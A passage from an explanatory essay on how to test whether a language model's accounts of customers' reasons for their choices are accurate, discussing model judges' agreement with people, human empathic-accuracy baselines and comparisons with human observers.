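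Model judgements may be consistent or unanimous and still not match people's. *From Citations to Contributions* found that a model repeated its own judgements more reliably than people did, but warns that the model could be repeating the same bias. In one story comparison from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), all five model judges preferred a story that only two of seven people preferred.

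Model judges can still be useful despite these problems. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) found that models came close to experts' level of agreement and were more reliable than crowdworkers. The researchers recommend validating a judge on the specific task, which here means checking that it can match reasons.

### What would a good score look like?

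People also find it hard to infer what others are thinking, so a precision of 25% may be less poor than it sounds. The students in Hodges and Kezer's study averaged 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men guessing their partner's thoughts earned about 20% of the possible points. Neither figure can serve as a pass mark for the company, because the two studies used different scales and passing thoughts may be harder to guess than reasons for ordering dinner.

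A better test would give human observers the same records as the model and have them write accounts of the same customers. Morris and colleagues' comparison of deciders with observers is a template for this. The company should also have everyone rank their reasons and then compare lists of the same length, since a cautious observer who gives one reason will usually have lower recall than a model that gives three.

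People's accuracy isn't an upper limit for models. *Reading Between the Lines* reports that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini were at least as accurate as 127 students at inferring people's emotions from transcripts in which those people described their experiences. However, the models had the person's own words, and recognising an emotion is a different task from finding the reason for a choice.

### Does the test ask too much of models?

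A waiter can guess why Ana ordered the pizza without testing the guess in a controlled experiment. Requiring that test of a model may seem unfair, especially since people are often wrong about their own reasons.

People's explanations need checking too, as Wang points out, and the proposed test isn't unusually strict. Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses, and Ickes's method scores people's guesses about one another. Giving human observers the same task and records as the model also makes the comparison fair. If they do no better than the model, the company has no reason to trust their accounts more than the model's.

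The objection is stronger against testing every account this way, because that would cost far more than most dinner recommendations are worth. The company could instead test a sample and use the results to decide how far to trust similar accounts. It would have to repeat the test before using the model to explain something else, such as why customers cancel their subscriptions.

A model should be checked more closely than a waiter because it can repeat one mistake across a million customer profiles. It would not be enough for the model to match human observers if the observers were usually wrong. If three quarters of the reasons given by each were unsupported, the company shouldn't redesign its menu around either set.
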